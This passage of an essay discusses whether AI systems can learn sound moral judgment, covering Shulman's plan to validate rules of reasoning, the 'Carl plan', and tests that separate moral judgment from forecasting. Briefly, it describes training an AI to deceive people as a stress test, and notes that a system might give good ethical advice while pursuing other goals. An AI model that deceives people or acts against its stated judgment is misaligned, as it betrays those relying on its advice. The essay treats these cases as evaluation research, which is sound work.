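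So outcomes can be evidence against the bridging premise, but only with the help of moral judgment. Suppose a city follows a welfare-maximising system for ten years and satisfaction rises exactly as forecast. If the residents then reflect on how they live and conclude that something has gone badly wrong, they have a reason to doubt the premise, especially if they began with different moral theories. A utilitarian could reply that the residents are mistaken, and another satisfaction survey would not show who is right.

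### Shulman's indirect route

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, has proposed a way to make progress on moral questions without a moral answer key. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggests finding out which ways of reasoning work best on questions whose answers we can know, then using them on harder questions, including philosophical ones. It would work roughly like this:

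1. Developers write down rules of good reasoning and train AI systems to follow them.
2. They measure how well each set of rules does on questions with known answers.
3. They choose a set that is small and simple, so that nobody can hide the answers they want in it.
4. They train an AI system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and fix any rule that lets it succeed.
5. They apply the finished rules to questions that data can't settle.

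Shulman's rules include asking whether you would judge a dispute the same way if the two sides swapped political positions, and stating a hypothesis before collecting the data. Shulman says only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, while studies that journals accepted based on their plans replicate about as well as they should. He would also test the rules on difficult predictions, such as whether a system given only the data available in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics.

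The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, describes a version called "the Carl plan". Several superintelligent systems would reason in different ways, with some trusting intuitions more and others preferring simpler theories. They would compete on mathematics, science and forecasting, and people would then ask the winners moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that humanity could, in principle, build AI systems that answer important moral questions correctly.

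The proposal is most promising when a moral dispute rests on bad reasoning about facts. Shulman gives the example of people who wanted to bar women from certain professions on the grounds that women didn't want to enter them. If that had been true, there would have been no need to bar them. Rules of reasoning that expose such arguments would improve moral judgment whichever theory of rightness is correct.

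However, good reasoning may not be enough if moral questions also require the right starting intuitions. For example, two systems might reason equally well and make identical forecasts when advising a police chief who could prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. One starts from the intuition that nobody may punish an innocent person to save others, and the other from the intuition that only the number of deaths matters. They would score the same on every verifiable question but give the chief opposite advice.

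The competition might even favour the wrong habits. Physicists can often safely distrust intuition and prefer simple theories, because they have measurements to correct them. A system that learned those habits from physics might favour a moral theory with a single principle, such as maximising welfare, and dismiss intuitions about rights, which are the main evidence against that theory.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that starting intuitions could be a problem, but replies that training a system to superintelligence might also give it accurate intuitions. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't make that mistake. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if this plan can't give us good answers, it is hard to see what could assure us that we had them.

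The example of scale shows why the reply is incomplete. Someone who chooses home visits over slightly cheaper buses for 20,000 passengers may not grasp how large 20,000 is, or may deny that such small gains add up. We can call their intuition a bias only after deciding whether the gains add up, which is a moral question.

Another comment on Forethought's site questions whether we have to rely entirely on performance in verifiable fields. We can also ask whether a system's rules are plausible in themselves, and adjust for how ethics differs from physics. A further comment suggests testing the systems on moral cases where we are already confident of the answer. That would rule out a system that approved of torturing people for fun. But people would supply those answers, as they do the answer keys that developers use now. Both of the police chief's advisers could also get all the undisputed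 cases right.

### Telling a moral judge from a forecaster

Training on welfare could make a system's choices look wiser just because it has become better at predicting consequences. A simple way to find out is to give the system the outcomes. Testers could present the same dilemmas with and without a reliable account of what each option will lead to, and ask a panel with varied moral views which choices are acceptable. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

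| Share of choices the panel accepts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System must forecast the outcomes | 70% | 80% |
| Testers supply the outcomes | 82% | 82% |

Here the improvement disappears when the system no longer has to forecast, so we see no sign that its moral judgment has changed. If the figure in the bottom row had risen to 90%, the system would have learned to weigh the same outcomes differently. Whether that made it a better judge would depend on how much we trust the panel.

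Testers could also use pairs of cases with identical effects on welfare. In one, the friend promised the money to the rowing club, and in the other he promised nothing. A system that only forecasts welfare would give the same advice in both. Different advice would show that the system takes promises into account. An act utilitarian would call that a mistake, and the test can't establish whether it is one.

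Shulman's rule about swapping sides suggests a test that people with different moral theories could accept. Testers would change a detail that nobody thinks is morally relevant, such as which political party a pensioner supports, and see whether the advice changes. A biased system would fail even if its forecasts were excellent. But a system that consistently applied a terrible principle would pass, so this test can only rule systems out.

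A harder test would adapt his idea about quantum mechanics. Developers could train a system only on texts from before 1750, say, and ask it about slavery or the rights of women. We would be impressed if it reached conclusions that most people accepted only much later. Some people reached such conclusions at the time. In about 1785, Bentham wrote an essay against punishing homosexuality, which went unpublished until the twentieth century. This counts in favour of his theory, which led him to a conclusion that few of his contemporaries would have accepted.

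The historical test has weaknesses, though. It assumes that later moral opinion is better, and it may use old texts that already contain the arguments that eventually won. There have also been few major changes in moral opinion, and they influenced one another, so a system could do well by luck. Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for agreement between systems that reason in different ways. This would help if the systems had learned from different sources, because systems trained on the same books might share the books' mistakes.

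All these tests assess the advice a system gives, but a system can give excellent advice without following it. Dung argues that a superintelligent system could write first-rate ethics papers and still not care what it ought to do, because training may give it other goals. Testers should therefore ask a system what would be right in some situation, then put it in that situation with a reward for doing something else.
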